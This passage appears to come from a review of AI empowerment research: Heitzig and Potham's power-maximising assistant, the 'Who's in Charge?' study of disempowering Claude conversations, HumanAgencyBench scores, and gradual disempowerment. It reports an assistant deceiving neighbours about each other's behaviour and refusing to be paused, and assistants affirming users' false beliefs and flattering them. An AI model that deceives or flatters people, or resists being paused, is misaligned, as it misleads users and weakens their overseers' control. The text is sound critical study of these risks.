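An assistant that maximises human power may have a reason to deceive people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant might give people false beliefs about how others will behave when accurate beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals. They expect this in situations where acting on accurate beliefs leads to a bad result for everyone.

For example, suppose two neighbours share a well. Each gains by filling extra tanks whatever the other does, so the well runs dry every summer and each neighbour is left with 1 bit of power. Each would stop if they thought the other would report them, but neither would report the other. If the assistant tells each neighbour that the other will report them, the well lasts and each has 2 bits. With the inequality parameter ξ set to 2, aggregate power rises from 1 to 3. It would fall again if the neighbours learned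 the truth, so the assistant also has a reason to keep deceiving them.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and the assistant's model of it. This would discourage the lie about the well if the penalty were large enough and the assistant could tell what people believed. However, it wouldn't cover lies about anything other than people's behaviour, such as lies about the assistant. It would also miss a lie that comes true. If the assistant tells each neighbour that the other is coming to repair a wall, and both turn up as a result, there is no gap to penalise.

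The paper leaves open whether such deception is undesirable, as it does for refusals to be paused, because both happen only when aggregate human power rises. That defence works only for someone who already accepts that power is what matters, and people who object to being deceived usually don't think that gaining more options makes the deception acceptable.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

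The January 2026 study *Who's in Charge?* counts someone as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. It concerns what happens to a person within their situation rather than how many options they have. A prisoner who understands their position and acts on their own values can count as empowered, although their channel capacity may be close to zero. The persuaded person in the hall may be disempowered despite having 2 bits of capacity.

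The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the company's assistant, Claude, in one week of December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs.

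| Type of distortion | What happens | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant supports or creates false beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the assistant | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

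The assistant emphatically agreed with what users already believed, including that they were the target of a conspiracy, more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. Users mostly asked for this kind of help. Some regretted sending romantic messages that the assistant had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

The figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because the study could detect it only if the user showed some sign of it in the same conversation. Someone who has been manipulated may never notice, so finding no cases of distorted value judgement is weak evidence that there were none.

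In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings, across all three types. Ratings were still above average where users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted against their values. Those low ratings are unsurprising, because the signs of such cases often included regret. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

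The study also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and helps to train assistants. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest hardly changed the share that were disempowering. Training on this model's scores might therefore do little to encourage or prevent disempowerment. In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

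### Grading assistants with a rubric

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, test the assistant's behaviour instead of its effect on the user. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action, and they chose six behaviours that should support it. For each behaviour, a language model wrote candidate user messages, from which they selected 500. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded the replies by starting at 10 points and deducting points for listed faults. The table gives the average scores of 25 models from 2025 and earlier:

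| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting a user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out an error the user didn't ask about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
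| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to act as a partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Meta's models scored highest on that measure, at 56.2%. Several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, but the newer Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

The test of value manipulation is narrower than its name suggests. In a typical case, the user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and must choose between that and an ordinary benefit such as money. The assistant loses points for steering them towards the money. The test reasonably measures respect for someone's stated values, but a single reply can't show whether an assistant would change those values over weeks of conversation.

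People also disagree about what good support looks like. When 468 people graded a sample of 900 replies, agreement between one person and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between o3 and the average person was higher, at 0.58. That makes o3 a fair substitute for a human grader, but it doesn't show that the rubric measures agency correctly. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to try to maximise the scores.

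Both studies use a language model to judge text against written criteria. This lets them cover manipulation and flattery, which the formal measures largely miss, without modelling everything the person could do. But their results depend on judgements, written into the criteria, about what supports a person. The formal measures have exact definitions, but someone still has to choose the states, goals and time horizon.

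Ratings of an assistant's behaviour could easily disagree with formal measures of empowerment. An assistant that refuses to play the role of a girlfriend is rated higher for maintaining boundaries, but the refusal lowers the user's empowerment by removing an outcome they could have brought about. An assistant is also rated higher for leaving a major decision to the user, even if the user's options are unchanged. Sturgeon and colleagues mention empowerment and POWER as ideas related to learning but calculate neither. *Who's in Charge?* also calculates no formal measure, so neither study shows how closely its ratings would match one.

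### Dependence and society-wide loss of influence

A person who can't decide what to do without an AI assistant may still have a lot of formal power while the assistant is available. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who asked an AI assistant whether to shower or eat first.

Heitzig and Potham's remedy, having the assistant assume that it might fail, prevents dependence only if the assumed risk is high enough. Suppose an assistant can either do everything for someone, which gives them 3 bits of power while it works and 0 if it fails, or spend time teaching them, which gives them 2.5 bits while it works and 2 if it fails. If each outcome carries a penalty of $2^{-I}$, where $I$ is the person's power in bits, the assistant will teach only if it puts the chance of failure above about 6.5%. An assistant that correctly estimated a lower chance of failure would therefore let the person become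 dependent.

However, losing a skill does not always make people less powerful. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. In its framework, the loss matters only if people need the skill to understand the world, judge what they value or act on it.

Dependence could also affect whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that as AI systems replace people in the economy and culture, people will become less able to keep those systems in line with human values, even if no single step looks alarming. *Who's in Charge?* adds that people may first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but express distorted values, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people want, even with humans still involved.

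It is hard to find an indicator that detects this. The share of work people hand over to AI rises both when they use it to free up time for things they value and when they have lost the ability to do the work themselves. User satisfaction and the reading on Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' monitor can also be high in both cases. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what people can still do without the AI and whether they could realistically stop using it.
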